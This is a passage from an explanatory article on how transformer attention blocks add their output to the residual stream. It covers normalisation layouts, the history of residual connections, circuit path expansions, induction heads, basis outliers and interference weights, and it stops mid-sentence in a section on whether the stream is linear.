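# How a transformer adds attention output to the residual stream, and what that addition tells us about model internals

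## The update, step by step

A transformer is a kind of neural network, and almost every large language model is one. It represents each token of a text (a word or a piece of a word) as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes those vectors through a stack of layers. The residual stream is the name for these vectors on their way from the first layer to the last. Attention blocks, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens, do not put new vectors in place of the old ones. An attention block computes an update of the same length as its input, and the network adds the two:

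x1 = x0 + H(x0)

Here x0 is the stream before the block, H(x0) is the update, and x1 is what the next block receives. The path that carries x0 past the block unchanged is the residual connection, or skip connection. Engineers introduced it to make deep networks trainable. It also interests people who study how language models work inside, because they can examine x0 and H(x0) separately.

### From tokens to logits

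The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 201,088 entries for gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025. An embedding table holds one vector for each entry, so the first step is to look up each token's vector. In gpt-oss these vectors have 2,880 coordinates. The first transformer, a machine translation model described in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), used 512.

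A transformer also needs information about word order. Vaswani and colleagues added a vector encoding position to each embedding, so the first operation on their stream was already an addition. gpt-oss instead uses rotary position embeddings, which rotate some of the vectors inside the attention blocks by an angle that depends on position. Its stream therefore starts as the embedding alone.

The network then applies its layers, each with an attention block followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Information moves between positions only in the attention block, since the MLP block processes each position separately. In the original design, the MLP block expands the vector from 512 to 2,048 coordinates, sets the negative ones to zero, and maps the result back to 512. gpt-oss replaces this single MLP with a "mixture of experts", in which a router picks four of 128 small MLPs for each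 token (four of 32 in the smaller model). The block still produces one vector per position, which the network adds to the residual stream. The larger gpt-oss model has 36 layers and the smaller one has 24.

After the last layer a matrix called the unembedding turns the final stream vector at each position into logits, one score for every possible next token. Softmax, a function that exponentiates the scores and divides each by the total, converts them into probabilities. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) writes out the whole path for the layout that is most common today. In slightly lighter notation, one layer takes the stream x to x″ in two steps:

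x′ = x + Attention(Norm(x))

x″ = x′ + MLP(Norm(x′))

and at the top of the stack

logits = Norm(x_final) · W_U

where W_U is the unembedding and Norm rescales a vector to a standard size. Following the recursion back to the bottom gives the definition that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use: the residual stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the previous layers. They describe blocks as "reading" from the stream and "writing" to it. Both words are shorthand. To read is to multiply the stream vector by a matrix, and to write is to multiply by another matrix and add the product. The stream itself does no processing.

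### Inside one attention block

In a model with the pre-norm layout just given, the residual stream holds a vector at every position before an attention block runs.

It begins by normalising a copy of each vector. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formulas for the two usual methods. LayerNorm subtracts the mean μ of the vector's d coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned gain γ and a learned shift β to each coordinate:

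LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate, and ε is a tiny constant, around 0.00001, that prevents division by zero. RMSNorm is simpler. It leaves out the mean and the shift and divides by the root mean square:

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / RMS(x), with RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

Llama, Mistral, Qwen and gpt-oss all use RMSNorm. The original vector, meanwhile, stays as it was and waits for the addition at the end.

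An attention block runs several attention heads in parallel. Each head multiplies the normalised vector at each position by three learned matrices to get three much shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The original transformer had eight heads per block, and these vectors had 64 coordinates each. The head uses queries and keys only to compute how much weight each position gets, and the values are the content it moves between positions.

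Next the head computes its attention pattern. For a position i and another position j, the raw score is the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by the square root of the key's length d_k:

s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d_k

The head divides the dot products because they tend to be large when the vectors have many coordinates. If the coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d_k. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such large scores would push softmax into a region where its gradients are very small. A language model also has to predict each token without using later tokens, so the head sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, a step known as masking. Softmax over the remaining scores gives the weights a_ij, which are positive and sum to one.

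(There is an exception to the last point. The heads in gpt-oss have an extra learned term in the denominator of the softmax, so the weights on actual tokens can sum to less than one. OpenAI explains that this lets a head pay no attention to any token. Such a head adds close to nothing.)

With the weights in hand, the head mixes the values:

r_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j

and multiplies the mixture by its output matrix W_O, which maps the short vector back up to the full width of the stream. The product is the head's update. Some recent models insert a gate just before this matrix. Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, describes one in Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model that the company Arcee AI released in January 2026: it rescales the mixture coordinate by coordinate. The gate changes the size and content of the update, and the addition goes ahead as before.

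In textbook descriptions, the block usually concatenates the mixtures from all heads and multiplies the result by one big output matrix. That is how one would program it, since a single large multiplication is faster. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to splitting the matrix into one slice per head, multiplying each head's mixture by its slice, and adding the products. So each head has its own update, and H(x) is the sum of these updates.

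They also merge the value and output matrices into one, the OV matrix. Leaving normalisation aside, the update of a single head at position i is

h_i = Σ_j a_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

where W_V is the matrix that forms the values. The two factors do different jobs. The attention pattern fixes which positions the information comes from, and the OV matrix fixes what the head writes for any vector it finds there.

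The last step adds the updates from all the heads to x_i. Vectors must have the same length to be added, so "Attention Is All You Need" gives every block and the embedding an output of 512 coordinates.

### Two heads at work

A stream with four coordinates is enough to show what this does. Take a text of two tokens, A and then B, with

x_A = (1, 0, 0, 0) and x_B = (0, 1, 0, 0)

and leave out normalisation. One can think of coordinate 1 as "this token is A", coordinate 2 as "this token is B", and coordinate 3 as "there is an A in the text so far". Coordinate 4 is spare. The question is what happens to the vector at position B.

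Head 1 gives A an attention weight of 0.8 and B a weight of 0.2, which means A's score before the softmax is higher than B's by ln 4, or about 1.39. The head's OV matrix is all zeros except for a 1 in row 3, column 1, so it reads coordinate 1 and writes to coordinate 3. Coordinate 1 is 1 at A and 0 at B, so the weighted average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and the head's update is (0, 0, 0.8, 0).

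Head 2 attends 0.1 to A and 0.9 to B. It reads coordinate 2, multiplies the value by −0.5, and writes the result back to coordinate 2. The mixture is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the update is (0, −0.45, 0, 0).

Adding both to the input gives

(0, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0.8, 0) + (0, −0.45, 0, 0) = (0, 0.55, 0.8, 0)

Head 1 has copied a fact about another token into B's vector, and head 2 has erased a little under half of coordinate 2. A block can therefore erase old information, even though it only adds to the stream, by writing the negative of that information. To erase all of coordinate 2, head 2 would need a factor of about −1.11 instead of −0.5, because it puts only 0.9 of its attention on B.

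A block that replaced its input would have passed on (0, −0.45, 0.8, 0). The only trace of token B would be the negative number, which is there only because head 2 happened to attend to B. With head 1 alone, the next block would receive (0, 0, 0.8, 0), and the current token could not be identified from that vector. With the residual connection, a head can add output unrelated to the current token without erasing the information about that token.

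At position A, the mask hides B, so both heads put all their attention weight on A. Head 1 adds (0, 0, 1, 0), and head 2 adds nothing because coordinate 2 is zero at A. The result is (1, 0, 1, 0).

Heads in trained models read and write along directions that mix many coordinates, but some resemble head 2. Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend mainly to the present token and whose OV matrices have large negative eigenvalues. For certain directions, such a head writes back a negative multiple of what it reads, as head 2 does with its eigenvalue of −0.5. The researchers took this as a hint that these heads delete information to clear space in the stream for later blocks, though they allowed that the deletion might happen only in some contexts.

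### Where the normalisation sits

The example left out normalisation, whose placement is the main difference in how models add attention output to the stream. *Transforming Rank* (2026) distinguishes between normalising the block's input, the block's output, and the stream after the addition. The table shows the result of each placement for the two heads, using RMSNorm with a gain of one and holding the attention patterns fixed.

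| Form | Formula | Models | Result at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | Norm(x + H(x)) | the 2017 transformer, BERT | (0, 1.13, 1.65, 0) |
| Pre-norm | x + H(Norm(x)) | gpt-oss, GPT-2, Pythia | (0, 0.10, 1.60, 0) |
| Normalised output | x + Norm(H(x)) | OLMo 2, Olmo 3 | (0, 0.02, 1.74, 0) |

The toy numbers exaggerate the differences because x_B is small compared with a normalised vector, and a trained model would have learned gains to match. The important difference is which quantity gets rescaled.

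Post-norm is the oldest arrangement. Vaswani and colleagues used it, and *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) gives their model and BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, as examples. The normalisation acts on the sum after every block, so it rescales the stream's old content along with the new update. A post-norm stream is therefore a running sum only if you account for the repeated rescaling.

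A pre-norm model normalises only the copy of the stream that goes into each block, so the stream itself stays a plain sum. Developers began to switch to this design early. *Learning Deep Transformer Models for Machine Translation* (2019) already contrasts the 2017 design with "recent implementations" that normalise the input of every block. *Transforming Rank* calls pre-norm the canonical architecture today. OpenAI's two open models, for example, apply an RMSNorm before each attention block and each mixture-of-experts block.

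*KiteNorm* (2026) reports renewed interest in post-norm, partly because very large activations can build up in pre-norm models, and reviews several attempts to make post-norm train stably. Stable training is still difficult. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) trained hundreds of configurations each of pre-norm and post-norm models, at sizes from 4 to 134 million parameters, and found post-norm consistently harder to tune.

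The Allen Institute for AI's fully open OLMo models have normalised the block's output since OLMo 2. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) explains that earlier versions normalised the input, and that OLMo 2 moved the RMSNorm to the output to make training more stable. The attention step became x + RMSNorm(Attention(x)). The block now reads the raw stream, and the normalisation controls how large an update can be. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a design that largely follows OLMo 2. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) confirms that the normalisation carried over, but calls it a "post-normalization structure", which is a common source of confusion. The normalisation comes after the block but before the addition, so the stream is still a plain sum, as in a pre-norm model.

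A model can normalise both the input and the output of a block, x + Norm(H(Norm(x))). Raschka finds four RMSNorms per layer in Trinity Large, arranged like those in Google's Gemma 3. In Trinity, the second norm in each block starts with a gain of about 1/√L, where L is the number of layers. Every update is therefore small compared with the stream early in training, and the model then learns the right size.

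A separate choice is whether the two blocks of a layer take turns. In the parallel form they do not:

x + Attention(Norm(x)) + MLP(Norm(x))

In a parallel layer, the attention and MLP blocks read the same vector, and the network adds both updates at once. In the two-token example, an MLP block that runs after attention would read (0, 0.55, 0.8, 0), while a parallel one reads (0, 1, 0, 0). No MLP block can use what head 1 added from A until the next layer.

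The reason for doing this is speed. A large model is spread over many chips, and each addition to the stream requires the chips to exchange and total their partial results. With one addition per layer instead of two, *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) notes, Google's PaLM model saves one of those exchanges in every layer. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), on an open model of that size, cites a 15% gain in throughput from an earlier codebase. (It also admits to a slip. The two blocks were supposed to share one LayerNorm, the code gave each its own, and the developers noticed when it was much too late to restart. Small experiments afterwards showed no difference in performance.)

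*Command A* (2025) reports that the parallel layout performs as well as the ordinary one in Cohere's open 111-billion-parameter model, with significantly higher throughput. Cohere kept the parallel layout in Tiny Aya, a 3.35-billion-parameter multilingual model from February 2026.

In all of these forms, the network adds the update with a fixed weight of one. A few large models from 2026 replace the plain sum with more complicated rules.

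### Where the addition came from

The residual connection is older than the transformer. In May 2015 Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, proposed layers in which part of the input could pass through untouched, on what they called "information highways". Their full paper, *Training Very Deep Networks* (2015), gives each layer two learned gates. If T(x) is the transform gate and C(x) the carry gate, the output is

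y = T(x) · H(x) + C(x) · x

so a layer can slide anywhere between transforming its input and merely handing it on. Ordinary networks became much harder to train as they grew deeper, while highway networks of up to 100 layers still trained well.

He, Zhang and colleagues removed the gates in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (December 2015). Their network, ResNet, computes y = F(x) + x, so it always adds x in full. They called F(x) the "residual" because the layers need to learn only what remains after subtracting x from the ideal output. They tested the additions by comparing networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Without the additions, the 34-layer network had a higher error rate than the 18-layer one (28.54% against 27.94%). With them, it had a lower error rate (25.03% against 27.88%), and the additions introduced no extra parameters.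 Unlike transformers, ResNet applies a nonlinear function to the sum after each addition.

In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues adopted residual connections from ResNet and put one around every block. They cited ResNet when describing this part of the model, without giving a reason for the choice. Two years later, *Learning Deep Transformer Models for Machine Translation* explained that stacking so many blocks without these connections would hinder the flow of information, and training would probably fail.

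Elhage and colleagues introduced the name "residual stream", in this sense, in 2021. These vectors were usually called "embeddings", but Elhage and colleagues objected to that word because it suggests that the vector at a position is about the token at that position. Often much of the vector is about other tokens, as coordinate 3 at position B is about A. The term began in interpretability research, but developers now use it too. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss gives the model's width as its "residual stream dimension".

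## What follows from the addition by algebra

Because every block adds its update to the stream, one can rearrange a transformer's arithmetic in ways that would not work if blocks replaced their input. Elhage and colleagues worked out these rearrangements, mostly for small attention-only models, which have no MLP blocks, and left out normalisation. The results are identities that hold for any weights, including the random ones a model has before training. They therefore show how to split a model's computation into parts, but not which parts a trained model relies on.

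### One update per head

The first identity is the one that gives each head its own update. For a block of two heads, with value mixtures r₁ and r₂ and slices W_O(1) and W_O(2) of the output matrix W_O, it reads:

W_O · [r₁ ; r₂] = W_O(1) · r₁ + W_O(2) · r₂

In the two-token example above, head 1's mixture at position B was the single number 0.8 and head 2's was 0.9. The output matrix has two columns, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, −0.5, 0, 0). Multiplying it by the stacked vector (0.8, 0.9) gives (0, −0.45, 0.8, 0), which is the sum of the two updates found earlier.

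Deleting one head therefore subtracts exactly one vector from the stream at that point. The other heads in the block still add the same vectors, because all heads in a block receive the same input, but the outputs of later blocks can change.

The identity doesn't establish whether a head is a natural unit of what the model has learned, since it would hold just as well if a single learned operation were spread over eight heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a trained model's weight matrices into learned components without regard to the boundaries between heads. Most components of the query and key matrices had nonzero weight in every head of their layer. The paper counts this as only weak evidence that heads share computations, because a small weight in a head may have no effect there.

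### The final vector as a sum

Since the stream is a running sum, its final vector at each position is the embedding plus every block's update. For the larger gpt-oss model that makes 73 vectors: one embedding, 36 attention updates and 36 MLP updates. Splitting each attention update by head gives a longer list with the same total. Because the unembedding is a matrix, it can act on each vector separately, and researchers use this to divide a logit among heads.

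The sum is exact, but each block's update depends on the earlier terms. Block 20, for example, computes its update from a stream that already contains the updates of blocks 1 to 19. The terms therefore show what each block wrote, but not which earlier terms it drew on. Tracing this requires expanding the updates themselves, which is possible for attention blocks as long as the attention patterns are held fixed.

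### Paths through a one-layer model

Start with a model that has no layers at all. It looks up a token's embedding and multiplies it by the unembedding. Write t_i for the vector that has a 1 at the vocabulary entry of the token in position i and zeros elsewhere, so that the embedding is W_E t_i. Then

logits_i = W_U W_E t_i

The product W_U W_E is a table with a row and a column for every vocabulary entry. A model that consists only of this product can learn only which token tends to follow which.

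Now add one attention block. Head h has an OV matrix W_OV(h) and gives position j the weight a_ij(h) when it computes its update for position i. The stream at i is the embedding plus the updates, and multiplying out gives

logits_i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j a_ij(h) · W_U W_OV(h) W_E t_j

The first term is the direct path, which runs from the current token along the residual connection to the logits. In larger models, this term often represents token pairs that general grammar rules don't predict, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". Each head adds one more path. Like the direct path, it has a vocabulary-by-vocabulary table, which shows how attending to a given token changes the logit of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries.

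The weights a_ij come from a second table for each head. In a one-layer model, ignoring position and the division by √d_k, the raw score between two tokens is an entry of W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E, so it depends only on those two tokens. To justify studying the two tables separately, Elhage and colleagues propose a thought experiment in which we run the model once, record all the attention patterns, and run it again with those patterns fixed. The logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, given by the expansion above.

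Together the two tables describe patterns of the form "A … B, then C", where the current token B attends to an earlier token A, and this raises the logit of C. Elhage and colleagues call these patterns skip-trigrams. They searched the tables of a trained one-layer model for large entries and found mostly copying. In 10 of the model's 12 heads, attending to a token raised the logit of that same token.

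The expansion also explains some odd errors. Suppose a head has learned "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Both "in" and "at" attend to "keep". The head's output table has no entry for the current token, so attending to "keep" raises the logits of both "mind" and "bay" after either word. The head therefore also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often saw such mistakes.

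However, a one-layer model can't always be read as a list of skip-trigrams. A head's attention weights sum to one, so more attention to one token means less to the others. For example, a head might score "blue" far above "up" and have an output table that is zero for "blue". In a text without "blue", the head attends to "up" and raises some logit. In a text with both words, it attends to "blue" and adds nothing. The effect of "up" therefore depends on the rest of the text, which no fixed table of three-token patterns can express. The path expansion is still correct for each text, given the model's attention pattern on that text.

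### What a second layer adds

Heads in a second layer read a stream that already contains the first layer's updates. Let h be a head in the first layer and g a head in the second. Expanding the logits as before gives the direct path, one path for every single head in either layer, and a new set of terms for every pair:

Σ_k Σ_j a_ik(g) a_kj(h) · W_U W_OV(g) W_OV(h) W_E t_j

Here h carries information from position j to position k, and g carries it from k to i. A two-layer model with 12 heads in each layer has 1 + 24 + 144 = 169 paths. An attention-only model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 13¹², or about 23 trillion.

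The middle of this product contains W_V(g) · W_O(h), where W_V(g) is the matrix g uses to form its values and W_O(h) is the matrix h uses to write its update. Elhage and colleagues use the term "virtual weights" for such a product of a later block's input matrix and an earlier block's output matrix. It describes how strongly the later block responds to each update the earlier one can write. The two blocks don't have to be adjacent, since an update stays in the stream unless a block between them cancels it. In the toy example, head 1 writes to coordinate 3. A later head that reads coordinate 3 with a factor of 1 has a virtual weight of 1 to head 1, and a head that reads only coordinate 4 has a virtual weight of 0.

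A later head has three input matrices, so it can use an earlier head's update in three ways:

| Name | Virtual weights | What the earlier update changes |
|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | W_Q(g) · W_O(h) | what the later head looks for from a position |
| K-composition | W_K(g) · W_O(h) | which positions match what it looks for |
| V-composition | W_V(g) · W_O(h) | what it copies from the positions it attends to |

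V-composition produces the terms in the logits that pair two heads. Each pair behaves like a single head whose attention pattern and OV matrix are the products of the two heads' own. Such a pair is usually called a "virtual attention head", as in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025). For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token make a virtual head that attends two tokens back. In the small two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, these paired terms had little effect on the loss.

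Q- and K-composition do not show up in the expansion of the logits at all, because it takes the attention patterns as given. They show up in the scores. If u_i and u_j are the first layer's updates at positions i and j, the raw score of a second-layer head is, up to the usual division,

(x_i + u_i)ᵀ W_QK (x_j + u_j)

where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K. Multiplied out, this is x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, which compares the two tokens as in a one-layer model, plus u_iᵀ W_QK x_j (Q-composition), plus x_iᵀ W_QK u_j (K-composition), plus a term with both updates. A second-layer head can therefore choose positions by what surrounds them, which a first-layer head cannot do on the basis of token embeddings alone.

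### The induction head

The best-known use of K-composition is the induction head. If a text contains "Mr Dursley" and later "Mr" again, an induction head at the second "Mr" attends to the earlier "Dursley" and raises the logit for "Dursley" as the next token.

To see how, take the text P Q R P with a start marker in front. A first-layer head attends to the previous token and writes its identity into coordinates that the embedding leaves free. After the addition the stream holds two facts at every position:

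| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current token | start | P | Q | R | P |
| Previous token | – | start | P | Q | R |

At each position, the induction head forms its query from the token at that position and its key from the token before it. The query at position 5 is P, and the only matching key is at position 3. If a match scores 4 and everything else scores 0, position 3 gets about 93% of the attention. The head forms each value from the token at that position, so it copies Q, the token that followed P last time. Without the first-layer head, the keys would contain no information about previous tokens, and all five positions would get 20% of the attention.

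At position 3, the induction head computes its key from the previous token and its value from the current token. This relies on the addition, which keeps information about both tokens in the residual stream.

Elhage and colleagues tested whether trained heads work this way by giving their two-layer model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The heads attended to the right positions, even though ordinary statistics about which word follows which are useless on such a text. The researchers also checked the weights. Matching a token with itself and copying a token both call for matrices with mostly positive eigenvalues, and every induction head had such matrices for both tasks. The researchers had picked out these heads by the size of their K-composition, but that did not guarantee the result, because a large product of matrices can just as well have negative eigenvalues. Larger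 models also contain many induction heads, built on the same link to a previous-token head.

The original account of that two-layer model was too simple, though. To see which heads were connected, Elhage and colleagues had computed, for every pair, the size of the product of their matrices relative to the sizes of the factors:

‖W_QK(g) W_OV(h)‖ / (‖W_QK(g)‖ · ‖W_OV(h)‖)

This is the version for K-composition, and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), which proposes a different measure, calls it the Composition Score. The published diagram showed significant K-composition with a single first-layer head and nothing else worth mentioning. Later the team found a bug. To save time, their code moved a factor from one end of a matrix product to the other. That is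 harmless for traces and nonzero eigenvalues, but it can change the Frobenius norm. With

M = [0 1; 0 0] and N = [1 0; 0 0]

for example (rows separated by semicolons), MN is zero and NM is not.

The code had accidentally measured something close to what an induction head does, namely how much its query draws on the part of the stream that the previous-token head writes to, which is why the induction heads stood out so clearly. In the corrected diagram, the link to the previous-token head is as important as before, but there is more composition overall, so the claim that this model had almost no other composition was wrong. Two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens.

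### Whether the coordinates mean anything

The toy examples give each coordinate a meaning only to make them easy to follow. If we multiply every matrix that writes to the stream, including the embedding, by any rotation R of the stream's space, and replace every matrix W that reads from the stream with W Rᵀ, the stream becomes Rx instead of x. Each block then reads W Rᵀ R x = W x, as before, so the logits don't change. For example, rotating coordinates 3 and 4 of the toy stream by 45 degrees would turn head 1's update of 0.8 in coordinate 3 into about 0.57 in each of the two coordinates, and the next block, with its matrices adjusted, would still read the same values.

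So Elhage and colleagues concluded that the stream has no "privileged basis", meaning no set of coordinates more likely than any other to line up with what the model represents. The neurons in an MLP block are different, because a nonlinear function acts on each of them separately and a rotation would change the result. If the stream's coordinates are arbitrary, a large feature should spread over all d of them, with roughly 1/√d of its size in each.

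In trained models, however, some coordinates do stand out. Tim Dettmers had reported that in large transformers certain coordinates reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates had values beyond 6 at some point, which is far out in the tails. As a more general test, they used kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are and should be 3 if the features point in random directions. The stream's kurtosis was far higher, and randomly rotating the same vectors brought it down to almost exactly 3.

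One possible cause was LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean over coordinates and has a separate gain for each coordinate. The team trained a model with a version that does neither, and the outliers were as bad or worse. Another possible cause was rounding error. To test this, they rotated the finished model in the way just described, and the loss barely changed from its baseline of about 3.02 nats. (The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token, measured in nats.) They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks. These learned as well as the ordinary model, and the stream's kurtosis was close to 3. Heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates the blocks computed in when all blocks shared one rotation, but nearly disappeared when each read and write had its own.

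After ruling out other causes, the three researchers suspected Adam, the optimiser that trained the model, but did not claim to have proved it. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's gradient, so its steps depend on the coordinates used to store the weights. A follow-up, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reproduced the outliers in a 12-million-parameter model trained on simple stories and found no preferred coordinates when plain stochastic gradient descent replaced Adam.

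*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) adds a proof and a cleaner experiment, though both concern rotations inside attention heads, not rotations of the residual stream. Applying the same rotation to a head's queries and keys leaves every attention score unchanged. Singh trained pairs of transformers that differed at the start only by such a rotation. The two stayed equivalent under gradient descent, up to rounding error, but diverged at the first step under Adam. By the end of training with Adam, their query-key products differed by 56% in relative Frobenius distance.

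But replacing the optimiser is not always enough. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained 1.4-billion-parameter models with Muon, an optimiser that does not favour any coordinates. They also gave each normalisation a single gain instead of one per coordinate, and added a learned matrix after the embedding, which Adam still trained. After 100 billion tokens, excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) was 1,818.56 in the Adam model and 0.04 in the model with all three changes. It ranged from about 67 to 1,575 in Muon runs that omitted one or both of the other changes, including one run that did not use Adam at all. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) keeps Adam and changes the architecture instead. Its theory is that outliers are useful because a huge coordinate makes the normalisation shrink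 all the others. Activations stayed much smaller once the model had another way to rescale.

So Adam probably explains part of the symmetry breaking, but not everything about how large the outliers become. This is consistent with the algebra, which describes what a model computes, not how training arrives at it. But it does mean that directions in a real stream cannot be assumed to be random. The special coordinates do not necessarily carry the meaning, and some evidence suggests that models can do without them. Park and colleagues' outlier-free model averaged 41.4 on ten benchmarks, against 41.5 for the one trained with Adam.

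### More neurons than dimensions

The stream carries everything that blocks pass to one another, but it has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and each neuron writes along its own direction. Halfway through a 50-layer model, 25 MLP blocks have written to the stream, which amounts to 25 × 4 = 100 neurons for every dimension. The remaining 25 MLP blocks have just as many neurons that read from it.

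Each attention head writes to a small enough part of the residual stream that any two heads can easily avoid overlapping. But in the models that Elhage and colleagues trained, each layer has 12 heads with 64 dimensions each, which add up to 768, the full width of the stream. Even if the embedding took up no room, the stream could fit only one layer's heads without overlap.

This count of parts does not measure how crowded the stream is at any one moment. Many neurons are inactive on a given token, several may write in the same direction, and some heads and neurons seem to clear out old information. Elhage and colleagues also found that in wide models the token embeddings and the unembedding mostly use a small fraction of the dimensions. But it is hard to see how 100 neurons per dimension could each have their own direction. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles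 to one another, but many more that are nearly at right angles. A model can use those with some crosstalk between them, an arrangement called superposition.

In a stream with two dimensions, five feature directions can be spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. If a later block reads along the same five directions, the virtual weight from each feature to its own reader is 1. The weight to each of the two neighbouring readers is cos 72°, about 0.31, and the weight to each of the two on the far side is cos 144°, about −0.81. These last four connections are unintended results of fitting five features into two dimensions, and they appear alongside the intended ones in the product of the matrices.

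### Interference weights

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied such unintended connections in toy networks, including one with 100 features squeezed into 20 dimensions. They trained the same network twice from different random starts and compared the virtual weights. The real connections were strongly positive both times, while the interference differed between runs. In a more elaborate toy network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, interference and real connections overlapped in size, so ignoring small weights would not cleanly separate them. They had seen the same overlap in a language model, for a feature that responds to base64, a way of writing binary data as text.

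Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, then looked for interference in a trained transformer. They built one small enough to analyse exhaustively, with a single layer, four heads, a stream of 256 dimensions, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and about 2.9 million parameters. It has no normalisation, so the path algebra applies to it exactly. Because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, they replaced the MLP block with a transcoder, a wider layer trained to reproduce the block's output using 4,096 features, few of which are active at once. An error term accounted for the difference between the transcoder's output and the block's. They then multiplied out every connection between tokens, positions, features and logits, which gave about 331 million virtual weights.

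A virtual weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, averaged over about 537 million tokens. Its helpfulness is how much the loss rises when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. Measuring helpfulness takes so much computation that it was done mainly for samples of weights.

The paper's leading example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, in capitals. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". On the direct path, however, the largest virtual weight from "IN" goes to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight usually has almost no effect, because other paths lower the score of "utions", and when it does have an effect, it makes the prediction worse. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the best weights from "IN". Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size moves "utions"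 from the top of the list to far down it, and lifts "E" to second place, behind "T".

Large weights are sometimes informative. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest virtual weights point to Chinese punctuation and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, as expected. But size alone cannot be used to distinguish helpful weights from harmful ones, because both occur at every size across the model. Effectiveness is more useful at the top of its range, where only helpful weights remain, but in the middle helpful and harmful weights are mixed.

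Large terms in a sum can also cancel, so looking at one term alone can mislead. One of the features fires on line breaks in computer code, and its largest positive direct weights come from position in the text. Position also reaches it through the attention heads, with the opposite sign, and the two contributions add up to nearly a constant. The direct weights alone would therefore wrongly suggest that the feature tracks position. The direct weight from the line break token is small. To find out how the feature works, Turner and colleagues had to look at its negative weights, which keep it from firing on other kinds of white space.

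Many of the virtual weights appear to be mostly interference. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, from around 3.4, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Choosing which weights to remove by size raised the loss much more. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, though often only slightly. An estimated 2.4% of the weights would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is still about 8 million weights, more than twice the number of parameters in the original model. These figures cover only one layer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, earlier work by the same group found many virtual weights between features that were never active together in millions of tokens.

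Turner and colleagues suspect that better units than tokens and transcoder features would give a shorter list. One alternative is to split the weight matrices into components that sum to the original. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that such methods recover the right mechanisms in toy settings, but that no one has yet tested them on weights with a known amount of interference. Olah and colleagues doubt the premise that mechanisms add up in the weights. Suppose a network has to double two features that are never active together, and stores them as the positive and negative halves of a single dimension. One weight of 2 doubles both features, but if the mechanisms added up, the weight would be 4.

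## Whether the sum makes the model linear

The path expansions treat much of a transformer as a chain of matrix products. Elhage and colleagues wrote that the residual stream has "a deeply linear structure". Unlike a ResNet, a transformer applies no non-linear function to the stream between blocks. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the additive structure justifies splitting the model's final output into linear parts. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, infers from the same structure that features in the stream are linear combinations of what earlier components wrote.

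A function f is linear if f(x + v) = f(x) + f(v) for every x and v, and if doubling the input doubles the output. If a model were linear, adding v would have the same effect on every text, which would be very useful to anyone who wants to change the model's behaviour. Whether it is linear depends on which function in the model we mean.

### Hewitt's objection

John Hewitt, a computer scientist at Columbia University, asks "linear with respect to what?" in a short note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. His argument starts from the sum itself. If e is the embedding and u_k is the update of block k, the final vector at a position is

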